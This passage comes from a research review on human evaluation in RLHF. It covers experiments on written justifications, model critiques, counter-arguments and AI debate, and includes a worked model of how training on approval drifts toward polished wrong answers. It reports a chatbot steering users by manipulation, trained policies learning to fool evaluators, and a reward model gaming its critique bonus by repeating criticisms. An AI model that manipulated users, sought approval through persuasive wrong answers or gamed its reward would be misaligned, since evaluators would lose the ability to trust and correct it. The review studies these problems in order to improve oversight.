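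The results were less favourable when people faced deliberate manipulation. Poonsiriwong and colleagues had 150 people plan a trip and research a presentation with a chatbot that sometimes tried to steer their choices. For example, it enthusiastically described a hotel that cost more and had lower ratings than the alternative. Whenever monitoring software detected manipulation, some participants received a warning, while others received the warning and had to write a reply before continuing.

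Participants went along with the manipulation 71.7% of the time without any help, 53.7% with the warning alone, and 63.0% with the warning and a compulsory reply. The researchers had predicted that the last group would resist best, but only the warning alone had a statistically significant effect. The two warning groups did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that writing did harm, but it gives no sign that writing helped.

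Replying to a warning differs from justifying a verdict. Participants also had to reply in the middle of another task, which may have felt like an interruption. They rarely recognised manipulation even when they resisted it, and 80% never flagged a manipulative message. People may therefore resist persuasion for reasons they could not have written down, which limits what their written reasons can reveal.

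### Answering before reading the argument

If evaluators commit to an answer before reading the AI's argument, the argument can't shape their initial opinion. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this approach with people who received AI recommendations. As *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) recounts, people relied less on bad advice when they had to decide before seeing it, but they preferred and trusted designs that did not require this. An annotation project can still require it, though annotators who dislike the rule may click any answer to get to the next screen.

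Later results were mixed. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a study in which 373 people assessed the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. Three methods of forcing people to think did not reduce bias from AI recommendations, and they were particularly ineffective for people who do not enjoy effortful thinking.

The approach also depends on whether evaluators can answer the question themselves, as Zhou's AI judge usually could. Suppose there are two possible answers, and evaluators approve an output only if it matches the answer they have already given. Their verdict is then right exactly when their own answer is, so evaluators who answer 60% of questions correctly will give the right verdict 60% of the time. They will approve about 40% of wrong outputs, assuming they and the AI don't tend to make mistakes on the same questions.

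That is well below the 65 to 70% in Wen and colleagues' study. But the rule would also reject 40% of correct outputs. If the AI were right 90% of the time, evaluators would be right more often if they approved everything.

If evaluators can change their answer after reading the argument, they can benefit from the AI's knowledge, but a persuasive argument could still mislead them. The first answer should probably be private and provisional, so that evaluators do not feel bound to defend it.

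### Evidence and quotations from outside the output

If evaluators must cite evidence that the output does not mention, they cannot simply reword its argument. In the sales example, the evaluator would have to find another passage in the report, which might well be the table of annual results. The requirement works best if the evidence is easy to reach. Warren and colleagues report that most of their participants opened both documents for every claim, whereas participants in an earlier study clicked on source links only 22 to 28% of the time.

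The question on the form can also affect what people look at. In early sessions of their study, Warren and colleagues asked participants whether each claim was true. Participants often concentrated on the evidence and ignored the AI's explanation. To draw attention to the AI, the researchers asked instead whether to use its prediction, and they added the time limit. Participants then focused more on the AI. These observations come from five people, and the researchers changed two things at once. Still, an annotation project that wants evaluators to consult the source could try asking whether the claim is true.

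Outside research does not always correct a false impression. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) showed people long answers written by GPT-4 and let them check the claims online. Participants became more confident in the answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong. Reading the answer first could have influenced what they searched for and how they interpreted the results. Looking for evidence before reading the argument might reduce this effect.

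Checking quotations is easier to automate. Software could search the source for each quoted passage and mark any it cannot find, which would expose many invented quotations without using much of the evaluator's time. Real quotations taken out of context would still pass. Showing "Sales grew by 8%" with the surrounding paragraph and its date would help, but the evaluator would still need to notice that the year was wrong.

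Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, measured how often people catch such mistakes. They had 2,784 people check greenhouse gas emissions figures against tables from company reports, and told them that an AI had extracted the figures. Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category in the table. They caught only 31% of errors when spotting them required understanding the rules for which figures counted. Finding a quotation in the source would not help much with this last kind of error.

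### Reasons for the answer an evaluator rejects

An evaluator who approves the claim that sales rose could also be required to write the best reason for thinking they fell. The AI's argument may not supply one, in which case the evaluator has to look elsewhere. But a persuasive output can include a weak argument against its own answer and refute it, which still gives the evaluator something to copy. Recchia and colleagues had participants read GPT-4's arguments for both answers rather than write their own, and found that this improved accuracy when the model was wrong, but not overall.

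A form should require about the same amount of work whichever verdict the evaluator gives. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, half the participants had to enter the correct figure whenever they called the AI's figure wrong, but had nothing extra to do when they accepted it. They accepted more wrong figures than the other participants and rejected fewer correct ones. Their overall accuracy was 68%, against 66% for the others, and an analysis that adjusted for other factors found no difference.

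The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites this experiment as evidence that people are less likely to correct an AI when doing so takes extra effort. The participants' accuracy suggests that they became more willing to approve the AI's output but no worse at judging it. In training, that would still reward a model for more of its wrong answers.

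## Reading critiques and counter-arguments before deciding

An evaluator who has to write down what is wrong with an answer must first find the fault. Someone else's objection points to a possible fault, which could help evaluators who can check the objection but would never have thought of it. An objection can also mislead them if it is false but persuasive.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) includes a critique that could both help and distract an evaluator. ChatGPT had written a program that was supposed to open files only inside a folder called "/safedir", and it checked whether a file's path began with that name. CriticGPT, an OpenAI model trained to criticise code, wrote that a folder with a similar name would pass the check, which a programmer can confirm in seconds by trying "/safedir2". But in the same critique it also criticised the program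 for opening files only for reading, although the task had not mentioned writing to them, so an evaluator has to separate the security hole from a quibble.

### Critiques help people find more faults

OpenAI researchers ran the two best-known experiments on critiques written by models. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) asked people to find as many faults as they could in summaries of stories and articles. Some also saw eight critiques from a model and could adopt any of them with a click. The people who saw critiques reported about 50% more faults than those working alone.

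Writers made some summaries deliberately misleading by planting a fault that was hard to detect. They later checked whether evaluators had found the fault and whether the evaluators' other criticisms were valid.

| Misleading summaries | No critiques | Eight model critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators who found the planted fault | 27% | 45% |
| Valid criticisms per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Share of criticisms that were valid | 73% | 71% |
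| Invalid criticisms per summary (calculated from the two rows above) | 0.23 | 0.39 |

Even with help, people missed the planted fault more than half the time. They made more criticisms, but the share that were valid hardly changed, so the number of invalid ones rose by about 70%.

Reading the critiques took almost no extra time. In an earlier version of the experiment, people found 0.74 faults per summary without help, 1.06 with four critiques and 1.31 with eight, taking about six minutes in each case. Most of the faults that assisted people reported came from the model, and they edited only 15% of the critiques they adopted, so they found more faults without having to write more themselves.

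McAleese and colleagues studied critiques of code. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written, then had other contractors review the programs. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent around 50 minutes on each program. The model CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than the reviewers did, but it also reported more imaginary bugs and made more trivial complaints. Reviewers who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote more comprehensive critiques than reviewers working alone, and raised fewer false problems than CriticGPT did alone. They mostly kept or deleted the model's comments and seldom added their own.

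Critiques that made more claims were more likely both to catch a given bug and to include a false claim. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this balance, but they did not know which setting would produce the best ratings for RLHF.

The contractors who compared critiques also had to explain their ratings in writing. More experienced colleagues reviewed a random sample of this work, a median of 14% of each contractor's tasks. A developer might require written explanations from any evaluator, but McAleese and colleagues used them for quality control and did not test whether requiring them improved the ratings.

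### More faults found, but not better choices

Both teams had trouble showing that finding more faults led to better verdicts. Saunders and colleagues originally gave critiques to people choosing between answers, and measured their accuracy against the combined judgment of five unassisted people. Human-written critiques made the choices significantly more accurate, but the gains from model-written critiques were too small to distinguish from noise. The researchers dropped the experiment because it needed so much labelling.

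McAleese and colleagues had a more reliable way to determine which answer was correct. Contractors saw two solutions to a hard programming problem, one that passed the problem's tests and one that failed, and had 20 minutes to pick the right one without running any code. Reading a critique of each solution did not significantly help. The researchers suspected this was because it had taken many attempts to generate solutions this hard to tell apart, while the critic wrote only one critique of each. Training on human approval may create a similar mismatch, since it also searches through many outputs.

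Another of their results looks more encouraging. CriticGPT reviewed training data that a human rater had called "flawless", and whenever it reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer with the critique. The second person lowered the rating substantially in 24% of these cases, while second raters without critiques did so for only 6% of "flawless" answers. But the 24% covers only answers that the critic had flagged, so the two sets of answers were different. Some of the lower ratings may also have been mistakes.

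Counting the faults evaluators find doesn't show whether they have become more discerning or only stricter. In the summary experiment, people given critiques found fault with 78% of the model's summaries, up from 54% without them, and their average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7.

The models in both experiments are now old. Newer critics should find more faults, but newer models may also make faults that are harder to find. Saunders and colleagues saw both trends in 2022. Larger models wrote summaries that were harder to criticise, but their ability to criticise their own summaries improved faster. The models also seemed to recognise flawed answers without always being able to explain the flaw, and this gap did not clearly narrow in larger models. A critic reporting no problem is therefore only weak evidence that the answer is sound.

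### Crowd workers who read an opposing argument

A critique is an explanation of what is wrong with an answer, while a counter-argument is a case for a different answer. *MicroTalk* (Drapeau, Chilton and colleagues, 2016) used counter-arguments written by crowd workers. The task was to decide whether a sentence implied that a person had lived in a place, and the rules were not obvious. Anyone who had held national office counted as having lived in the country, but being born or working in a city did not count as having lived there.

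One group of 51 workers gave only verdicts. Another group of 116 gave a verdict, wrote a justification, read an argument for the opposite answer and could then change their verdict.

| Group | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Verdict only | 59% |
| Verdict and justification, before reading the counter-argument | 66% |
| Verdict and justification, after reading the counter-argument | 71% |

Seven points of the 12-point gain came before workers read the counter-argument on the question they were answering. Writing justifications is only one possible explanation for those 7 points. Workers gave each verdict before they justified it, so writing could have helped only by making them think ahead or by improving their answers to later questions. By the later questions they had also read several counter-arguments, which may have taught them the rules. Drapeau and colleagues also could not rule out that the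 longer task had retained a different kind of worker.

Counter-arguments can also do damage. In an early version of the system, bad arguments talked almost as many workers out of a correct answer as good arguments talked out of a wrong one. Whether this kind of exchange helps depends partly on how accurate people are to begin with. Suppose a share *a* of evaluators start with the right answer, and everyone then reads an argument for the opposite one. If the argument corrects a share *c* of those who were wrong and misleads a share *m* of those who were right, then

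change in accuracy = (1 − a) × c − a × m

Suppose good arguments are more convincing than bad ones, so that reading counter-arguments corrects 30% of the evaluators who were wrong and misleads 20% of those who were right. Accuracy then rises by 10 percentage points if it starts at 40%, stays the same if it starts at 60%, and falls by 10 points if it starts at 80%. So counter-arguments should help most where evaluators are usually wrong, as Wen and colleagues' evaluators were after the task-specific training run.

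Drapeau and colleagues looked for workers who would respond to good arguments but not bad ones. They selected those whose practice justifications scored above the median for complexity on a standard readability formula, on at least four questions out of five. These "discerning workers" improved from 63% to 78% accuracy after reading counter-arguments. The paper's summary gives the improvement as 58% to 78%, but the 58% comes from unselected workers who had not read counter-arguments. The selected workers were no more accurate than the rest before reading anything, so the complexity of their writing predicted only how well they would handle an argument. A chatbot can now produce complex sentences for anyone, so the same filter would probably work less well today.

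Better-written arguments changed workers' answers more often, but about the same share of those changes were corrections. On five of the sentences, workers read a counter-argument written either by another worker or by the researchers. They changed their answer 20% of the time after reading a worker's argument and 46% of the time after reading the researchers'. Accuracy after reading was 71% with workers' arguments and 80% with the researchers', a difference that was not quite statistically significant. If both groups started out equally accurate, these figures imply that about two in three changes were corrections and one in three was a new mistake. A skilled critic who is sometimes wrong would also cause more corrections and more new mistakes.

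For the same money, the full MicroTalk system reached 84% accuracy with selected workers, compared with 64% for the best way of combining verdicts without arguments. These figures suggest that MicroTalk was more effective than buying extra labels, although Kutlu and colleagues describe it as less effective. Most workers made the same mistake on these hard questions, so additional verdicts stopped helping after the first three or four.

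However, the experiment has a serious limitation, because all 20 sentences supported the claim and the correct answer was always "true". The gain shows that arguments for "true" were more convincing than arguments for "false" on these sentences, but not that workers could tell true claims from false ones, since they never had to reject a false claim outside the practice questions.

### Talking to someone who disagrees

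A written counter-argument may miss the reason an evaluator went wrong. *Cicero* (Chen, Bragg and colleagues, 2018) put pairs of workers who disagreed into a live chat, where they could question each other and respond to specific claims. The study used MicroTalk's sentences and three more, so nearly all the correct answers were again "true". Discussion raised workers' accuracy by an average of 16.7 points, compared with 6.8 for workers who read a single written counter-argument (p = 0.014).

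The discussion group had several advantages. A discussion took a worker 225 seconds on average, while reading and responding to a written argument took 14. In total, workers in the discussion group spent about 29 minutes arguing, compared with 4 minutes for the other group. They also justified every answer in writing, whereas workers in the other group did so only when nobody before them had given the same answer. It is therefore unclear how much of the extra gain came from tailored objections rather than more time or more writing. The samples were also small, with 38 people in the discussion group and 12 in the other.

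The transcripts suggest the content of the objections mattered. When workers changed their minds, an argument had convinced them in 79% of cases, and in another 18% they had learned something about the rules. When discussions ended in agreement on the right answer, 42% included a direct refutation of the partner's answer and 25% included a request to explain it.

In a second task, based on the word game Codenames, discussion raised accuracy from 66.7% to 98.8%. Players had to find a word related to the good clues but not the bad ones. In one practice puzzle, the good clues were "suit" and "tie" and the bad ones were "corporation" and "speed". "Knot" goes with "tie", but a knot is also a unit of speed, so the answer is "card". That objection is easy to verify once someone raises it. Chen and colleagues had checked that each puzzle had a single best answer and that testers accepted the arguments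 against the alternatives. Only 12 people took part, and there was no comparison group.

Objections to AI outputs are rarely this easy to settle. The workers in these chats also believed their own arguments, whereas a model trained on human approval may produce whatever argument persuades people.

### Two advisers or one

Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018 having two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a human judge. They hoped that lies would be harder to defend than to refute. The first tests with people used human writers instead of AI systems. In Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues' *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), each writer argued for either the right answer or a tempting wrong answer to a question about a story of roughly 5,000 words, and supported it with up to three quotations. Crowd workers then had 90 seconds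 with the story to decide which answer was right.

Quotations made the workers more accurate, and the workers did best when they saw the quotations without the arguments. About a quarter of those surveyed afterwards said they mistrusted the arguments.

The writers in the earlier study could not respond to each other, so a follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), added rebuttals. It also allowed up to five minutes per judgment and used 16 judges who had done well in a pilot. The judges could decline to answer, and in some rounds the payments strongly encouraged this unless they were at least 75% sure.

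| What judges saw | Encouraged to decline if unsure | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story and quotations | Slightly | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| The same, with arguments and rebuttals | Slightly | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |
| Story and quotations | Strongly | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% |
| The same, with arguments and rebuttals | Strongly | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% |

Arguments and rebuttals made no significant difference under either payment scheme. One of the questions shows why a rebuttal might fail. It asked what an alien ship was mainly concerned with, and the options were delivering its passengers unharmed to its masters, which was correct, or delivering them unharmed to bounty hunters. Both writers quoted the same line, in which the machine says its masters will be displeased if the passengers arrive damaged. The decisive objection to the wrong answer was that the story never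 mentions bounty hunters. No quotation can prove that, so a judge would have to read the whole story or take the writer's word for it.

Later experiments found that debate did help. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), judges could not read the source text, but the people or AI models advising them could. Judges who heard two opposing advisers were more accurate than judges who heard only one, and needed less information to decide. The lone adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time, an arrangement researchers call consultancy. Khan and colleagues (2024) used language models as advisers and also found that debate helped judges who could not see the text. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) describes what appears to be the same study as showing a benefit for both human and AI judges.

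The main difference seems to be access to the text. A judge without it depends on the advisers for everything, so a second adviser supplies evidence that the first left out. Parrish and colleagues' judges already had the story and quotations for both answers, which left the arguments little to add. The baselines also differed. Consultancy is easy to beat, because a judge who always trusts the adviser is right only half the time. Debate can therefore be better than a single unreliable adviser but no better than spending a few minutes with the source.

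Quotations matter for the same reason. In some of the debate research where judges lacked the text, software confirmed that quotations were genuine, which gave judges evidence they could trust whichever adviser they believed. Parrish and colleagues' results suggest that such evidence may explain much of the effect usually credited to the arguments. Extra rounds of argument are a weaker explanation, since adding a round of rebuttals did not help in their follow-up study. But the writers in that study only responded to fixed texts, and the judges could not question either side.

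This research also found that judges did better in debate and worse in consultancy when advisers were more skilled. Recchia and colleagues report that Khan and colleagues also saw consultancy judges do worse with more skilled advisers, agreeing with them more often whether or not the advisers were right. An evaluator reading one well-argued AI output is in much the same position as a consultancy judge. If the pattern holds, an opponent becomes more valuable as outputs become more persuasive, provided the opponent is equally skilled and can see the evidence.

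### Human trials from 2025 and 2026

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent trial with people. Its 507 participants judged scientific and technological topics that few people know much about, such as mirror life and supersonic aircraft. They chose between two statements and said how confident they were. Most then read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements, with three turns of up to 100 words each. Others read a single copy arguing for one statement, which was false half the time. All participants then chose again.

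Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% in the main debate group (p = 0.028) and went from 51.3% to 48.8% with the single adviser. The debate group's gain is less impressive than it looks because the group started below 50%, so people would have improved somewhat by dropping their first answers and guessing. The percentages imply that 53 of the group's 92 people were right at the end, which is not significantly better than chance.

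Two other groups read the same kind of debate before discussing it. Across all three groups (about 324 people), accuracy rose from about 48% before reading to 59% after reading, before any discussion. That is clearly above chance but still modest for a choice between two statements. Judgments made with at least 85% confidence after reading were more accurate, at 75%, but they made up only 28% of the total.

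Discussing the debate with other people afterwards did not improve accuracy. The group that did so was 63.0% accurate before the discussion and 62.2% after it. Chen and colleagues' pairs gained much more from discussion, but they had not already read the best arguments for both sides.

AI judges reacted differently from people. GPT-5.2 became more accurate after reading debates (84.9% to 90.4%), while Claude Sonnet 4 appeared to become less accurate (85.3% to 78.9%, p = 0.068). Carro and colleagues note that in earlier work with AI judges, debate was not consistently better than answering directly when judges had the same information as the debaters. Experiments with AI judges may therefore be a poor guide to whether objections help human evaluators.

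Recchia and colleagues tested arguments for both answers in a more ordinary setting, where the AI was usually right. Their 192 participants made a first guess on questions about law, medicine and an invented language called Lojban, then chatted with a model known to answer three of their four questions correctly. The half who first read both arguments ended up 73% accurate, compared with 69% for the others, but the difference was not significant in the planned analysis. The model alone was 75% accurate.

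Reading both arguments made people less likely to move towards the model's answer. But the researchers found no sign that this effect was larger when the model was wrong, so people may have become more sceptical of the model in general. That would also explain why they became more accurate on the questions the model got wrong. Their stated probabilities matched the outcomes less well than those of people who had not read the arguments.

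Some participants produced objections by questioning the model. In 72 cases, a participant answered correctly although the model's original answer was wrong. In 40 of these, the participant got the model to contradict itself or pieced together the right answer from several of its replies. In 20 others, the model gave the right answer this time.

### Opposing content or the evaluator's own writing

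If the benefit came entirely from opposing content, developers could supply critiques and stop asking evaluators to write anything. Some of the evidence fits this idea. Carro and colleagues' participants improved by reading a debate and choosing again, without writing reasons. In Koriat and colleagues' experiment, writing a reason against one's own answer improved calibration, while writing a reason for it changed almost nothing.

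But requiring justifications can help even when evaluators read no counter-arguments. Tao and colleagues' students read no objections, yet they accepted far fewer flawed suggestions when they had to justify their decisions. MicroTalk's workers were also already more accurate before they read the counter-argument to their current answer, although earlier counter-arguments may have contributed. And opposing arguments often don't help on their own. They did not help Parrish and colleagues' judges, and showing workers arguments for both sides before they answered did not make them more accurate in Drapeau and colleagues' study.

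Timing may explain some of these differences. In the experiments with clear gains from opposing arguments, people had committed to an answer before they read the other side. In the two that found no gain, people saw both arguments from the start. Answering first gives people reasoning of their own to compare with an objection. Without it, they may just choose the better writer. Recchia and colleagues' participants are an exception, since they also guessed first but showed no clear overall gain. This explanation remains a guess because the studies differ in so many other ways.

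It also matters whether the evaluator can check the objection. An evaluator can confirm in a few seconds that "/safedir2" passes a program's test, or that a knot is a unit of speed. It is much harder to check a claim that a long story never mentions something, or a criticism of code that the evaluator cannot run. In those cases the evaluator has to decide whom to believe, and a persuasive model has the advantage again.

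Evaluators can still copy their reasons when they are given critiques, because rewording the critic's objection is as easy as rewording the output's argument. A form could instead ask what evaluators found when they checked the objection. For the file program, "I tried /safedir2 and it opened" would be a good answer, and a reviewer could repeat the test.

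## What happens when a model is trained on ratings that come with reasons

In almost all the experiments described so far, people judged a fixed set of outputs, whereas in RLHF their ratings are used to train the model, which changes its later outputs. Requiring written reasons could therefore help evaluators catch a model's current mistakes but work badly once the model has been trained on their ratings. In Tao and colleagues' study, students accepted far fewer flawed suggestions from GPT-4.1 when they had to justify their decisions, but the model was not trained on those decisions, so it could not adapt to the flaws they still missed.

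### How approval changes a model's outputs

Developers usually reward a model for high ratings but penalise it for drifting too far from the model they started with. They look for the policy π that maximises

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π₀ is the starting model, and β sets how heavily training penalizes the policy π for drifting from it. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the policy's outputs y. It is zero if the two models give each output the same probability, and it grows as those probabilities move apart. A smaller β makes training put more weight on reward relative to staying close to π₀.

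The best policy under this objective is

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(R(y)/β)

where R(y) is the reward for output y. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short proof. Differentiating the objective with respect to the probability of each output, while requiring the probabilities to add up to 1, gives log π(y) = log π₀(y) + R(y)/β + c, with the same constant c for every output. The formula is much older than language models. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) notes that physicists call it the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, that Kappen (2005) and Todorov (2007) derived it in control theory, and that researchers working on language models largely rediscovered it.

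If the reward for an output is the chance that an evaluator approves it, training multiplies the ratio between two kinds of output by exp(gap/β), where the gap is the difference in their approval rates. With β = 0.1, a gap of 0.10 multiplies the ratio by 2.7, and a gap of 0.40 multiplies it by 55. If writing reasons lowered every output's approval rate by the same amount, the gaps would stay the same, and so would the trained model.

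### When every answer is wrong

In an invented example, a model answers every question in a set wrong. 80% of its answers give little support, and the other 20% include a quotation or figure that an evaluator could cite. Evaluators who give only a verdict approve 50% of the answers with little support and 60% of those with a quotation or figure. Evaluators who must also write reasons approve 25% and 65%, respectively, because they struggle to justify approving an answer with little support but can cite a quotation or figure when there is one.

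Before training, requiring written reasons lowers the false positive rate from 52% (0.8 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.60) to 33% (0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.65). But it also widens the gap in false positive rates between backed and bare outputs from 0.10 to 0.40. The table shows what happens as training pressure increases.

| β | Backed share, no reasons | Backed share, with reasons | False positive rate, no reasons | False positive rate, with reasons |
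|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 20% | 52% | 33% |
| 1 | 22% | 27% | 52% | 36% |
| 0.2 | 29% | 65% | 53% | 51% |
| 0.1 | 40% | 93% | 54% | 62% |
| 0.05 | 65% | 99.9% | 56% | 65% |

With β = 0.1, the false positive rate is 54% without reasons and 62% with them, so the ranking has reversed. The two rates are equal when β is about 0.18. The reversal happens because training on the evaluators' verdicts led the model to stop producing the kind of output that written reasons helped them reject, although they are no worse than before at judging either kind.

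The size of the gap matters less if developers generate many candidates and keep the highest-scoring one, as Bansal and colleagues did with 64. At least one of the 64 would almost certainly be backed. If the reward model always scored backed outputs higher, developers would keep a backed output whether or not evaluators had written reasons, and the false positive rates would be 60% and 65%.

### When the model can also be right

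In the first example, the model has no honest way to earn approval. In a second example, 50% of its outputs are correct, 40% are bare and wrong, and 10% are backed and wrong. Evaluators approve wrong outputs at the same rates as before. They approve 70% of correct outputs when they don't write reasons and 80% when they do, perhaps because looking for a reason helps them confirm a right answer. Training again uses β = 0.1.

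| Share of all outputs | Before training | After, no reasons | After, with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50% | 84.6% | 95.4% |
| Bare and wrong | 40% | 9.2% | 0.3% |
| Backed and wrong | 10% | 6.2% | 4.3% |
| Wrong and approved | 26% without reasons, 16.5% with | 8.3% | 2.8% |

Written reasons now reduce approved mistakes to about a third of what they would be without them. Yet the false positive rate is still about 62% with reasons and 54% without, as in the first example. The few remaining wrong outputs are nearly all backed, and evaluators approve most of those. A developer who tracked only the false positive rate would conclude that written reasons had made things worse, even though users would encounter far fewer approved mistakes.

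The examples differ mainly in whether the model can produce correct answers for training to favour, though fairly few are enough. If the starting model were right about 1% of the time, with its wrong outputs in the same proportions, approved mistakes would make up about 51% of outputs with or without written reasons. Reasons do harm when the model starts below that 1% rate and help when it starts above it. This is why it also matters for written justifications whether the model in Wen and colleagues' reading experiment could have learned to be right, which is disputed.

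The result also depends on how much more often evaluators approve correct outputs than backed wrong ones. In the example, writing reasons widens this gap from 10 to 15 percentage points. If evaluators who wrote reasons approved only 65% of correct outputs, the same as for backed wrong ones, approved mistakes would rise to 11% of all outputs, above the 8.3% without reasons. The two methods break even when evaluators who write reasons approve about 68% of correct outputs. The approval rate could easily fall below that for short correct answers that are hard to write about.

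The assumption that the model has only three kinds of output is less realistic. Suppose that one in a thousand of its outputs before training is a wrong answer argued so well that evaluators who write reasons approve it 95% of the time. Such answers would make up less than 1% of outputs after training with β = 0.1, but 78% with β = 0.02. A form can therefore work well under light training and fail under heavy training because of outputs too rare to appear in a trial run beforehand.

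The formula assumes that training reaches its optimum and that the reward equals the true approval rate. Real training stops earlier, and a reward model only estimates approval. Reward models trained on comparisons also use a different scale, so β = 0.1 has no fixed meaning outside the example. Evaluators might also adapt, for instance by learning to distrust quotations. That would narrow the gap between outputs backed by quotations and outputs without them, but only if somebody told the evaluators which approvals had been mistakes.

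### Rewarding the reasons themselves

In both examples, written reasons affect training only by changing the verdicts. Developers could also use the text itself. One tempting rule is to count an approval only if its reason cites specific evidence, which would exclude lazy approvals such as "clear and thorough".

This could backfire badly, because the rule rewards outputs that are easy to write about. In the second example, suppose approving evaluators cite specific evidence for 60% of correct outputs, 30% of bare wrong ones and 90% of backed wrong ones. The average reward is then 0.80 × 0.60 = 0.48 for a correct output and 0.65 × 0.90 = 0.585 for a backed wrong one. After training with β = 0.1, the model would be right 63% of the time instead of 95%, and approved mistakes would make up 24% of its outputs instead of 2.8%.

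Recent projects have used evaluators' written reasons to train generative reward models, which write a critique of two responses before choosing between them. Developers then train a policy on the reward model's choices, so the human reasons affect the policy only through what the reward model learned from them.

### NVIDIA's preference data

Much of this work relies on the written reasons in a 2025 dataset that Wang and colleagues collected at NVIDIA. They trained conventional reward models on the preferences and tested them on RM-Bench. This benchmark contains good responses from one strong model and versions with planted errors, occasionally just a single changed word. It also includes longer and more heavily formatted versions of the responses, so it can show whether a reward model prefers a wrong answer because it looks better.

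The reward model trained on the English data often chose the wrong response when it was the longer one. It chose the correct response 84.6% of the time when both were concise, but only 59.8% of the time when just the wrong response was long. Adding formatting to the long wrong response lowered this to 54.9%, barely better than guessing. Under the annotation guidelines, length should not normally have affected the rankings. A second reward model, trained on annotations in other languages, was much less affected, with accuracies of 84.7%, 78.3% and 76.7% in the same three conditions. Both groups of annotators had to give reasons, so the requirement cannot explain the difference between the models, and it did not stop the English one from favouring length. No group rated without giving reasons, so nobody can tell whether the bias would have been worse without the requirement.

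Having the reward model write a critique first did not solve the problem either. On pairs where the wrong response had the advantage in style, the generative model trained on the English data scored 72.1%, compared with 71.1% for the conventional one. With the other languages, the generative model did worse (75.1% compared with 80.0%). The two types started from different base models, so the comparison is rough. The generative models were much better at mathematics, where working through a problem can reveal the error.

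A companion project, *HelpSteer3* (2025), used written feedback without turning it into a reward. Annotators commented on how helpful responses were, and other annotators edited the responses to address the comments. The researchers then trained one model to write feedback and another to make edits, and used both to improve answers before users saw them. A mistaken comment could still make an answer worse, but this use of feedback does not itself train a policy to seek approval.

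### Reward models that learn from human critiques

A reward model that chooses between two responses can pick the right one by luck. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens by comparing models' critiques with the reasons NVIDIA's annotators had written. When Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the right response, its critique was flawed 26% of the time. The figure was 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a smaller specialised model. In one example, a model correctly preferred an answer about the French Revolution but claimed that both answers were factually correct, while the human critic had found inaccuracies in the rejected one. On maths problems, by contrast, right answers rarely came with invalid reasoning, because there are too many possible answers for a guess to be likely to succeed.

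Researchers at Alibaba rewarded a reward model for its reasons as well as its choices. The model received 0 for choosing the wrong response, 1 for the right one, and a bonus if its main points sufficiently matched the human critic's. Because few datasets include human critiques, the researchers trained another model to predict the bonus for data without them. Across seven benchmarks, average accuracy was 64.8% with the bonus and 61.6% without it.

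The critiques also became more specific. Reward models trained only on choices relied on words such as "comprehensive" and "clear", much like annotators who approve an answer without checking it. Models trained with the bonus used words such as "incorrect" and "unusable" more often, and their vocabulary of adjectives and verbs grew from 1,633 to 4,436.

But the reward model also learned to exploit the bonus. When the researchers scored it on how many of the human critic's points it covered, it produced too many criticisms and its benchmark results got worse. They switched to a measure that also penalised irrelevant points. In longer runs, the model then began repeating the same criticism, and the bonus rose while its choices became less accurate. The researchers then told the model that compared the critiques to check for repetition. This shows how quickly a measure of good reasons can become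 unreliable when a model is trained on it, although here a reward model was exploiting its own training, rather than a policy exploiting evaluators.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, used human critiques in more detail. They trained one model to list the points that a good critique of two responses should cover, and another to mark each point as matched, missing or incorrect in the reward model's critique. With m points matched, u missing and e incorrect, the critique scores

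2m / (2m + u + 2e)

A critique that matches three of five points, misses one and misstates one scores 6/9, or 0.67. If it left out the misstated point, it would score 6/8, or 0.75, so omitting a point is penalized less than misstating it. The formula counts only points on the list, so a false criticism about anything else doesn't lower the score.

Li and colleagues trained two base models on 60,000 comparisons, 12,000 of which had human critiques from NVIDIA's data. Average accuracy across seven benchmarks was 69.2% and 70.3% when training included critiques, compared with 65.9% and 67.4% when it used the choices alone. On RM-Bench, the benchmark most relevant to polished wrong answers, the gains were smaller, at 1.3 and 2.1 points.

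The researchers also varied the number of human critiques from zero to 12,000 while keeping all 60,000 verdicts the same. The more critiques they used, the better the reward model became. This is good evidence that written reasons contain useful information that verdicts don't. The experiment cannot show whether writing reasons improved the annotators' judgments, because the verdicts never changed.

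Both methods depend on the human being right. Suppose an annotator prefers an answer and gives its statistics as the reason, but the statistics are invented. A reward model that makes the same choice and cites the same statistics gets the full bonus, while one that identifies the fabrication and chooses the other response gets nothing. Training on reasons would then teach the mistake more thoroughly than training on verdicts alone. Such cases may be uncommon in NVIDIA's data, because the responses came from 17 models available in August 2024, none of which had been trained on these annotators' verdicts. They would become more common if developers collected reasons for the outputs of a model trained to get high ratings from those annotators.

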